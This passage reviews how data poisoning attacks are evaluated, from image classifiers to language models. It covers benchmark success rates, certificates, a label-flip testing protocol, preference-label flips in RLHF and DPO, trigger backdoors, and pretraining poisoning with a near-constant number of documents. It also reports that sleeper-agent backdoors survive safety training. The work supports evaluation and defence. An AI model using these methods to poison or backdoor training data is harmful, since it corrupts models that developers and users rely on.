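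This measure can also overstate an attack's strength. If a network trained on clean data already classifies that airplane as a frog, the attempt counts as a success even if the poison had no effect. A success rate therefore needs a baseline, which is how often the victim makes the same mistake after training on clean data.

The number of attempts also affects how precisely researchers can measure a success rate. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. When $p$ is near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 attempts and 16 points with ten. To distinguish two attacks whose true success rates are 5 points apart, researchers would need about 800 attempts with each.

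### Four attacks under common conditions

By 2020, researchers had tested most new attacks under conditions they chose themselves. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the tests of four attacks in their 2021 conference paper, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* Two were feature collision and *convex polytope*, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons. The other two were backdoor attacks that use correctly labeled poisons and a small patch as the trigger.

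For each attempt, they randomly drew one of ten trained networks, a target and the images to alter. They first imitated each attack's original test, then changed one condition at a time. These are the success rates over 100 attempts:

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
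| Standard training | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Smaller pixel changes | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Extractor trained on other data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's design unknown | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

"Standard training" combines *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on small random batches, with rescaled pixel values and *data augmentation*, which trains the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images. (The table uses the paper's detailed results, although its main text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope.)

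Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, an alternative that adapts the step size for each weight. Their results support this for the convex polytope attack. With augmentation, its success rate was 37% under Adam and 12% under SGD. Feature collision, also with augmentation, succeeded 42% of the time under Adam and 51% under SGD, a difference small enough to be chance. The original tests of the two backdoor attacks already used SGD, so the drops in their success rates must come from the changes to the data.

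Augmentation also makes the victim a better classifier. Rescaling and augmentation raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 95%, and that of the small network used to test feature collision from 74% to 86%. The high success rates in the first row therefore came partly from attacking weak victims.

Testing a single pair of classes can also mislead. The original experiments often tried to get airplanes classified as frogs, or frogs as ships. With those pairs, feature collision succeeded 80% of the time and convex polytope 83%, slightly below their rates with random pairs. The exact target image mattered much more. Mirroring it after the poison was prepared cut the rates to 7% and 40%. An attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a particular car can't choose the photograph in advance, so a success rate for one exact image is a poor measure of that threat.

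Schwarzschild and colleagues designed a common benchmark. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 85% of CIFAR-10 targets when the attacker knew the victim's frozen feature extractor, but on only 8.5% when the extractor was unfamiliar. Gradient matching was the strongest CIFAR-10 attack against victims trained from scratch, succeeding on 26% of targets. That figure is the average of 45% on ResNet-18, which the attacker had used to craft the poison, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11.

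An attacker who doesn't know which feature extractor the victim uses can craft poisons against several. With 250 feature-collision poisons crafted on one extractor, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against that extractor and 17% against others. When the attacker used several extractors, success fell to 79% against the known extractor but rose to 69% against others. A test on the known extractor alone would rank the second attack lower, although it is far more useful when the attacker has to guess the victim's extractor.

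These benchmark figures are several years old, and later tests have produced much higher ones. Xu and colleagues found 79% for gradient matching, compared with 45% in the benchmark, even though both tests used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and a 1% budget. However, their victims trained for 40 passes through the data instead of 200, and their targets were all airplanes.

### One per cent of what?

Researchers usually state the budget as a share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while increasing the size of the training set, with the other conditions close to each attack's original test:

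| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex polytope was the strongest attack with 500 images and the weakest with 50,000, while the clean-label backdoor went from weakest to strongest. The original tests differed in other ways, so the researchers repeated the experiment under identical conditions. Convex polytope's success rate rose from 19% with 500 images to 33% with 2,500, then fell to 4% with 50,000. Feature collision's success rate varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend.

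No single unit of attack strength works for every attack. Copying every training example ten times doesn't change a least-squares line, and flipping the same share of each group of copies has the same effect as before, so the percentage of labels flipped is the right unit for this victim. If the victim is instead a nearest-neighbour classifier and the attacker wants to change one prediction, flipping the label of the closest training example is always enough. That one flip is 0.2% of a set of 500 examples but 0.002% of a set of 50,000, so here the right unit is the number of flips.

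A percentage also doesn't show whether an attacker could realistically get that much data into the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. In a problem with 1,000 equally sized classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the dataset.

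### What the attacker believes and what happens

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) studied how tests can overstate what the attacker knows. FAIL stands for four limits on the attacker: which *features* they know about, which learning *algorithm* they can imitate, which training *instances* (examples) they have seen, and which features they have the *leverage* to change.

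StingRay, an attack by Suciu and colleagues, adds correctly labelled training examples that resemble a chosen target. To test the attack, the attacker adds the examples to a surrogate model's training data, retrains the surrogate and checks whether it misclassifies the target. Suciu and colleagues report three success rates. The *perceived* rate is measured on the attacker's surrogate. The *actual* rate is measured on the victim when the attacker launches only the attacks that worked on the surrogate. The *potential* rate is measured on the victim when the attacker launches all of them.

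One victim was Drebin, an Android malware detector based on a linear SVM. The attacker wanted it to accept a particular malicious app and could add poisons equal to at most 0.5% of the training set. These are the results of 1,717 attacks under each condition:

| What the attacker knows | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |
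| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| A tenth of the training examples | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| Everything except the SVM's settings | 38% | 35% | 48% |

The attacker who knew a fifth of the features almost always failed, despite expecting to succeed far more often than the attacker who knew everything. The surrogate had fewer features for recognising malware, so it was probably easier to fool than the real detector. In the last row, by contrast, some attacks that failed on the surrogate would have worked on the victim.

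The perceived rate comes from a retrained model, but the measurement is realistic only if that model also resembles the victim. Even when the attacker had complete knowledge, the rates differed for one of the other victims, a neural network that classified images. The perceived rate was 78%, the actual rate 70% and the potential rate 74%. Suciu and colleagues traced the differences to the software, which processed the training examples in an unpredictable order.

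### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate over random targets can hide large differences between them. Xu and colleagues took the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to have each one classified as each of the nine other classes. They ran each of these 900 attacks against eight networks trained from scratch. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% of them worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

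They suspected that the hard targets were images that a clean network classifies correctly throughout its training. To measure this, they trained $M=100$ clean networks for $N=40$ passes each and checked every network's prediction after every pass. The *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA) of a test image $x_t$ with true label $y_t$ is the share of these predictions that are correct:

$$\mathrm{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}.$$

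The experiment used gradient matching to attack the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, for a total of 72,000 attacks across all classes, wrong labels and repeated runs. For airplanes, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time in the high-EPA group and 94% of the time in the low-EPA group.

Some attacks in the low group would have succeeded without poison. One car in the study had an EPA of 0.0275, so clean networks almost never classified it correctly. But a network can give each image only one label, so in any training run at most one of the nine attacks on an image can succeed without poison. Such successes can account for at most 11 percentage points of the low group's success rate, far less than the 47-point gap.

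Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate on the hardest targets, which they call a worst-case evaluation because these targets are the worst case for the attacker. If the attacker can choose among many targets, such as malicious apps to get past a detector, the easiest targets matter more. If the attacker needs to change the prediction for one particular image, the difficulty of that image matters. Reporting the whole distribution of success rates covers all these situations.

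A larger budget didn't remove the difference between the groups. In a smaller test with ten hard and ten easy targets, gradient matching succeeded on the hard ones 64% of the time with a 1% budget and 73% with a 5% budget. It succeeded on the easy ones 70% of the time with a budget of only 0.1%.

### Predicting vulnerability from clean models

EPA separates extreme targets well but is much less informative about ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success rate was −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in success that a straight-line prediction from EPA would explain, which is about 2% for gradient matching and 26% for Bullseye Polytope. A correlation of −0.14 is too weak to be of much use for an individual image, although Xu and colleagues describe the correlations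 as consistent evidence for the measure.

EPA also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. In one test there, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA images and 25% against low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. The researchers suggest that the networks had too few images per class to learn properly, which made their predictions during training too noisy.

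EPA draws on many networks at many stages of training. A simpler predictor is one finished network's confidence in the correct label. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplane images for which the finished networks had almost equal confidence, 99.85% and 99.99%. Gradient matching succeeded on 47% of attempts in the first group and 91% in the second. They conclude that final confidence doesn't predict vulnerability. This is a somewhat unfair test, because they had restricted the second group to images with a confidence above 98%. But it does show that a finished network can have almost the same confidence on two images that differ greatly in how easy they are to poison.

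Their *poisoning distance* uses the weights of a finished network in a different way. Starting from the clean weights $w_c$, it asks how large a single gradient step would have to be for the network to give the target the attacker's label $y_p$:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta>0 : f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_w \ell(x_t,y_p;\,w_c).$$

Unlike EPA, $\delta$ has a different value for each label the attacker might want. Computing all nine values for an image takes 1.3 seconds, whereas one training run from scratch took up to 100 minutes. For each true class, the researchers compared the hardest and easiest wrong labels to induce. The average $\delta$ was larger for the harder label in eight of the ten classes. The two averages usually differed by less than the standard deviation between images, so $\delta$ too is a better guide to groups of images than to individual ones.

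The six-point example from earlier shows one way $\delta$ can mismeasure how hard a target is to poison. The victim's slope is $1/3$, and every test point becomes misclassified when the slope turns negative, so all targets are equally hard to poison. But with squared loss, $\delta$ is 0.028 for a target at 3 and 0.125 for a target at 1. The weight has to move the same distance in both cases, but the gradient is 4.5 times as large for the target at 3, so a smaller step size is enough.

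Xu and colleagues also estimate a minimum poisoning budget, $\tau$, by applying a theorem by Lu and colleagues to the weights reached by the gradient step. The theorem concerns how much poison it takes for training to settle at given weights, so $\tau$ is a minimum only for attacks that aim for those exact weights. Other weights might also misclassify the target and need less poison, in which case an attack with a budget below $\tau$ could still succeed.

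The experiments support using clean models only to help researchers decide which targets to test first, or to help defenders decide which predictions to check. Retraining a victim for every possible target would take far too long. But someone still has to retrain victims on a sample of the attacks to find out whether the clean models' ranking holds for a given dataset, and it didn't hold for TinyImageNet.

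### How much random flips can tell us

An optimised attack should do more damage than flipping labels at random, so judging one requires reliable figures for random flips. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests random flips on two image collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. The researchers flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels and trained three standard classifiers.

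The experiments used one fixed random seed, so each figure comes from a single choice of images and flips. Some of the results are probably noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the linear SVM lost 5.2 points of accuracy with 5% of the labels flipped, 6.6 points with 10% and 6.0 points with 20%. On MNIST, the random forest lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points at every budget. With 2,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a point for each of the random forest's accuracy figures.

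The larger effects are more believable. Flipping 20% of the MNIST labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7.1 points. This gives a rough idea of what random errors do to one untuned classifier, but not what an attacker could do by choosing the labels. The study includes no optimised label flips, so the small accuracy loss it found for random forests can't show that they resist label attacks.

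### Attacks and certificates

If an attack fails after retraining, we learn only that those particular changes did little harm. In the six-point example, flipping $\pm1$ causes no test errors, but flipping $\pm4$ makes every prediction wrong. The harm from any tested attack is therefore a *lower* bound on the worst harm possible with the same budget.

A *certificate* is a proof that gives an *upper* bound on what an attack can do. For a single prediction, it guarantees that no set of up to $r$ label flips can change it after retraining. If a certificate guarantees a prediction against 10 flips and an attack changes it with 14, the smallest successful attack needs between 11 and 14 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call a certificate *exact* if it gives the largest number of flips that is always safe. Other certificates give a smaller number, which makes the victim look more vulnerable than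 it is.

### A certificate from random relabelling

Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain a certificate by replacing the victim's classifier with a *smoothed* one. If each training label is flipped independently with probability $q$ before training, the resulting classifier's prediction for a test point is random. The smoothed classifier predicts the most likely class, and $p$ is that class's probability.

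An attacker who flips $r$ labels before this process begins changes the probabilities of the random label sets, but the old and new distributions still overlap. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is

$$r(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The winning class stays the same as long as this divergence is at most $-\tfrac12\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)$. Solving for $r$ gives the number of flips that the certificate can guarantee:

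$$r \le \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big((1-q)/q\big)}.$$

Rounding down gives these values:

| Winner's share of the vote | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.3$ | $q=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 flips | 4 flips | 19 flips |
| 99.9% | 1 flip | 8 flips | 34 flips |
| 99.9999% | 3 flips | 18 flips | 76 flips |

For a given vote share, more random noise gives a stronger guarantee, but it also makes the classifiers worse and the vote closer, so the defender has to balance these effects. In the six-point example with $q=0.1$, the correct class wins more than 98% of the vote, but the formula guarantees the prediction against zero flips, even though no single flip can change any of the smoothed predictions. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a tighter calculation that guarantees predictions against about twice as many flips for the same vote share, but it takes much more computation to prepare.

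Training a classifier for every random relabelling would be impossible, so the method uses least squares, whose predictions are weighted sums of the labels with fixed weights. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random terms, limits how often the losing class could win. The method needs no random sampling, and its guarantee holds with certainty.

They tested it on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. They attacked an ordinary classifier built on a frozen feature extractor, and for more than 99% of test images they could change the prediction by flipping at most 23 training labels, or 1.3% of the training set. With $q=0.0001$, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of test images.

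With so little noise, most random relabellings leave all 1,800 labels unchanged. The formula guarantees a prediction against 23 flips only if the losing class's share of the vote is below about $3\times10^{-185}$. No realistic number of sampled classifiers could establish a share that small, so the mathematical bound is essential. The researchers needed a high-precision arithmetic library to compute the bound.

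On CIFAR-10, with $q=0.12$, half the test images were correctly classified and certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels. These figures hold even if the attacker chooses new flips for each test image, so an indiscriminate attack may do much less damage than the certificate allows.

The protection also reduces accuracy on clean data. For handwritten 1s and 7s, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the undefended one. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier so, as Sabanayagam and colleagues point out, such methods don't measure how robust an ordinary network is.

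### Votes from separate parts of the data

Another kind of certificate comes from splitting the training data into separate parts, training one classifier on each and letting them vote. A flipped label can affect only the classifier trained on the part that contains it. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2, and ties go to the current winner. The attacker has to change four votes to change the result. If we know nothing about the classifiers, we have to assume that a single flip is enough to change a vote, so the certificate guarantees the result against only three flips.

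Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve on this by calculating how many flips each classifier can withstand. If each of the eight winning votes took five flips to change, the attacker would need 20 flips, and the certificate would rise from three to 19. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with very wide neural networks, their method with ten parts certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than the older method did with 1,000. The older certificate had made it seem necessary to split the data much more finely than needed.

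### A protocol for label-flip attacks

The following procedure would avoid most of these problems:

1. **State the budget in full.** Give the number of flips, their share of the training set and the number in each class. If possible, repeat the test with training sets of different sizes.
2. **Limit the attacker's knowledge.** Say which data, features and settings the attacker has, and choose the flips on a surrogate that uses only those. Keep the final test labels out of the attack.
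3. **Add matched random flips.** Flip the same number of labels at random, with the same changes between classes as in the attack. Use several random draws. The difference between the attack and this baseline shows what the choice of individual examples adds.
4. **Taint the validation data too.** Apply the flips before the victim separates training data from validation data, as in the corrected graph tests.
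5. **Tune the victim.** Let it choose its settings separately for the clean, randomly flipped and attacked data, with the same number of trials in each case. Use the augmentation and other training methods that a competent user would use.
6. **Retrain with several seeds.** Use at least ten combinations of data split and starting weights, and use the same combinations for all three versions of the data. Report the spread as well as the average. If the standard deviation is 3 points, ten runs give an average with a standard error of about one point.
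7. **Report both scores.** Give the frozen score before retraining and the error on clean test data afterwards, for the attack and for the random flips. For targeted attacks, also report how often clean training produces the attacker's label, and show the results for easy and hard targets separately.
8. **Add a certificate where one exists.** Make sure that it applies to the same victim and the same budget as the attack.

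In the six-point example, the attack on $\pm4$ has a frozen score of 12 and causes 100% test error. Matched random flips, one in each class, average a frozen score of 7.6 and a test error of 11%.

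## Language models, where retraining is costly to repeat

Ten retraining runs per condition are feasible for a graph network that trains in seconds, but rarely for a large language model, so evaluators use few runs, small models or only part of the training. The labels also differ in kind, and a false label may pass through two rounds of training before its effect on the language model appears.

### From preference labels to a language model

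Developers collect *preference labels* to teach a language model which answers people like. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Flipping the label swaps the preferred and rejected answers without changing any text.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer first uses the labels to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score $R$. The developer assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(R(A)-R(B))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to its starting point.

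*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. It treats an answer as having a high reward if the trained model is more likely to produce it than the starting model was. A flipped label therefore affects the language model through one round of training instead of two.

A small change in the rewards can cause a large change in the language model. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 55 prefer A. The best-fitting reward model scores A higher by $\log(55/45)=0.20$. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the ideal trained model gives A with probability $\sigma(0.20/\beta)$, which is 88% for $\beta=0.1$. An attacker who flips ten of the labels favouring A changes the reward difference to $-0.20$ and the probability to 12%. Ten random flips would lower it only to about 83%. With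 $\beta=1$, the attacker's flips would change the probability only from 55% to 45%.

### Flips that pass through a reward model

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, followed flipped labels through both rounds. Their attack, RankPoison, tries to make a model's answers longer without making them more harmful. Longer answers cost customers more when they pay by length. They used LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of harmlessness comparisons.

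RankPoison selects only from pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter. It uses a clean reward model to discard most of these pairs, then flips the labels of the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length. The random baseline draws from the same initial group, so both methods flip labels only in favour of longer answers.

The discarding step is almost the reverse of a fixed-classifier attack. With the reward model's loss, flipping a label raises the frozen loss by exactly

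$$-\log\sigma(-m)+\log\sigma(m)=m,$$

where $m$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. RankPoison keeps the quarter of the training pairs for which $m$ is closest to zero. The frozen model serves to protect the victim's safety training, not to make the attack stronger.

Here are the results after both rounds of training, with length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

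| Labels | Reward model favours longer answer | Average answer length | Answers longer than clean model's | Reward model's safety accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.5% | 63 | – | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 46.1% | 74 | 57.1% | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 50.2% | 86 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 9.9% |

RankPoison added about 23 tokens to the average answer, compared with 10 for random flips. Its advantage held at poisoning budgets from 3% to 20%, but not at 1%. Random flips led to longer answers on 57.1% of prompts, but this overstates their effect, because a second model trained on clean labels would probably also give longer answers than the first to almost half the prompts.

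The advantage over random flips came from ranking by length, which requires no trained model, and not from the frozen model. When Wang and colleagues left out the discarding step, 82.4% of answers were longer than the clean model's, the average length rose to 116 tokens, and harmful answers rose to 16.7%.

The reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the language model's safety. Random flips barely changed the reward model's safety accuracy but nearly doubled the share of harmful answers from the language model. In another test, the researchers replaced the clean reward model in the discarding step with a separate harm classifier. The poisoned reward model's safety accuracy was then 65.4%, compared with 65.8% without any discarding, but only 8.3% of the language model's answers were harmful, half the share without discarding. An evaluator who tested only the reward model would have seen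 almost no difference, although this version may have looked safer than it was because the same classifier also judged the final answers.

### A fixed-classifier attack on direct preference optimisation

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested a true fixed-classifier attack in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They trained a clean model with DPO, calculated its implied reward difference $m$ for every pair, and flipped the pairs with the largest values. DPO uses the same form of loss as the reward model, so these flips maximise the frozen score.

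They then retrained three 7-billion-parameter models on a set of 42,537 comparisons. In the main experiments, the attacker also added a trigger to the prompts of the poisoned pairs, and the evaluators measured how harmful the answers were when the trigger was present. These are the average ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data, on a scale from 1 to 5 with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen with the frozen model |
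|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Model-guided selection clearly beat random selection after retraining once the budget reached 0.5%, or about 212 pairs. A second measure, based on a clean reward model, gave the same result for all three language models. At 0.1%, model-guided selection had no consistent advantage.

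Flipping labels without adding a trigger was much less effective. On Mistral 7B, the attacker had to flip 25% of the labels with guidance from the frozen model to match the effect of flipping 50% at random, which leaves the labels with no information about which answer is better. Pathmanathan and colleagues call flipping even 25% impractical.

Part of the advantage may come from avoiding counterproductive flips. As with SVMs, flipping a label that the clean model already disagrees with tends to help the victim. Preference labels are noisy, and the clean reward model in the RankPoison experiments agreed with only about 70% of the test labels, so a random attacker makes many such flips. An attacker who ranks pairs by $m$ makes none until the pairs with positive $m$ run out.

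The experiments also show that retraining can greatly change the loss on poisoned data. The guided attack chose the flips with the *highest* loss under the clean model. After Mistral had trained on data with 5% of the pairs poisoned, removing the 10% of pairs with the *lowest* loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs. The retrained model had fitted these pairs unusually well, probably helped by the trigger, so a defender who searched the high-loss pairs would have missed most of the poison.

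More detailed information from the frozen model didn't improve the attack. Ranking pairs by how closely their gradients matched the average gradient beat random selection, but did less damage than ranking by $m$. Ranking by $m$ may work only for DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that choosing pairs by their reward difference gave no advantage under PPO in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They suspect that PPO's two rounds of training make it more resistant, but they didn't test this.

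Planning for retraining doesn't always help when the victim is a reward model, either. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to raise or lower the rewards of chosen outcomes. It tests a gradient method for the bilevel problem against simple ranking methods, such as flipping the labels of the pairs most similar to the target. The best method varied between tasks, and the ranking methods often did about as well as the gradient method and sometimes much better. In a safety task with LLaMA-7B, flipping only 0.3% of the labels succeeded nearly 100% of the time. This attack was targeted, so its budget isn't directly comparable with the 25% needed to make a model more harmful in general.

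### What can be predicted exactly

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show that part of the retraining problem disappears if the language model is a linear function of fixed features. Let $v$ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let $m$ be the implied reward difference under the current weights. The pair's gradient is

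$$-\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,v \quad\text{with the original label},\qquad \beta\,\sigma(m)\,v \quad\text{after a flip}.$$

A flip changes the gradient by $\beta v$, which doesn't depend on the weights. The change therefore stays the same throughout retraining, and the attacker can calculate it once.

The attacker can then use the idea behind gradient cancelling, the attack on frozen feature extractors, with flips instead of added images. If the pushes from a set of flips exactly cancel the clean gradient at some harmful weights, a suitably regularised victim will end up at those weights. Finding such a set is hard because the attacker can only choose from a fixed collection of pushes, and there may be no combination that works.

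Tests of the search methods used real comparisons, but the target was chosen so that a solution existed. In one test with 50 pairs, both methods found all seven planned flips. After retraining, the model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. This confirms the calculation but doesn't measure how often an attacker could reach a harmful target of their own choosing.

A larger test by the same researchers shows how a defence can look stronger than it is. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) trained a linear model on features from a frozen text encoder, using 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attacker flipped the 48,000 pairs with the largest $\|v\|$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and attacked models was 0.155. A defence that removed the 48,000 pairs with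 the largest $\|v\|$ reduced it to 0.018.

The attacker and defender both ranked pairs by $\|v\|$, which a flip doesn't change, so the defence removed exactly the pairs that the attacker had flipped. The remaining divergence reflects only the loss of 30% of the training data. Against an attack that chose its flips to reach a target model, the same defence with regularisation gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for regularisation alone. This second test is much more informative because the attacker and defender no longer used the same ranking.

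### Poisoned text in pretraining

Language models learn from a huge collection of text before preference training. An attacker can try to poison this *pretraining* by publishing documents that a developer might later collect from the web. Pretraining has no rater labels to flip, so the attack consists of inserted text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported what they described as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so the share of the data that had to be poisoned was about 43 times smaller for the largest training set than for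 the smallest.

An evaluator who extrapolated from the smallest training set by assuming that poisoned documents must make up a fixed percentage of the data would overestimate the number needed for the largest set by the same factor. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. In smaller experiments, they also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the placement of the poison.

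The result doesn't hold for flipped preference labels. In the linear DPO model, an attacker who wants the victim to reach particular weights needs at least $\|g\|/2\beta$ flips, where $g$ is the clean gradient at those weights. Since $g$ is a sum over all the comparisons, this minimum grows in proportion to the size of the dataset if the mix of comparisons stays the same. Yang and colleagues also cite *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical analysis in which the number of *added* poisoned comparisons has to grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset.

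The difference is probably due to how much clean data counteracts the attack. To change a model's general behaviour, the attacker has to outweigh clean examples of that behaviour, and a larger dataset contains more of them. A backdoor changes the response to an input that clean text rarely contains, so adding clean text does little to weaken it.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Before releasing a language model, developers usually follow pretraining with *supervised fine-tuning* on example answers and then preference training. A test immediately after pretraining therefore measures an intermediate model, much as a test of the reward model does in RLHF. Either later stage could weaken the effect of the poison.

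Evidence is mixed on whether poisoned behaviour survives later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which poisoning a small fraction of the pretraining text produced harmful behaviour that survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But Souly and colleagues found that simulated alignment training sharply reduced the effect of their backdoor. The outcome may depend on the behaviour the attacker plants and how much later training opposes it, so a result for one attack can't establish whether others would persist.

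Some researchers avoid the expense of pretraining by planting a behaviour through fine-tuning and then applying safety training. Hubinger and colleagues did this in their 2024 work on "sleeper agents", and the planted behaviour survived. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) points out that this method requires fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and questions whether a real attacker would have such access. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove an established behaviour, but it didn't test whether a few documents scattered through pretraining would establish one.

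### Substitutes for full retraining

The most common substitute is a smaller model. Pathmanathan and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models, and Wang and colleagues were limited to models of at most 13 billion, so neither group tested how flipped labels affect much larger ones. Models of the same size can also differ. When frozen, Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top-ranked 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. This suggests that flips chosen with one model may work poorly on another, but overlap doesn't measure damage. Testing this would require retraining one model on flips chosen with another.

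Evaluators can also save computation by training fewer weights. Pathmanathan and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This is still a full rerun for a victim who trains that way, but it doesn't show how a model would respond if all its weights could change. Yang and colleagues simplified much further by using a linear model. Their large experiment could run on one computer, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their models on eight high-end graphics processors. But in a real language model the features would change during training, so the exact calculation of a flip's push would no longer hold.

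Evaluators can also rerun only one stage. *PoisonBench* (2024) inserts poison during preference training and leaves supervised fine-tuning unchanged. This is realistic for an attacker who can reach only the preference data, but it doesn't test what would happen if the poison entered earlier. Replacing a stage with one that takes less compute is riskier. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned data that worked under PPO failed to produce the same general effect under supervised fine-tuning alone, so an evaluator who tested only the fine-tuned model would have concluded that the data was harmless.

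Evaluators also reduce the number of training runs. The main results for RankPoison and for the DPO attack give one value per condition and no measure of the variation between training runs. Testing more prompts measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. If the standard deviation between runs were 5 percentage points, the difference between two attacks with one run each would have a standard error of about 7 points. With three runs each, it would be about 4 points.

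RankPoison's 16-point lead over random flips would probably hold up under that much variation, but many smaller differences would not. With a limited number of full runs, an evaluator would usually learn more by repeating one promising attack and its matched random flips than by trying a new attack in every run. Smaller models can help choose that attack, if the evaluator doesn't treat their scores as estimates of the damage to the full model.
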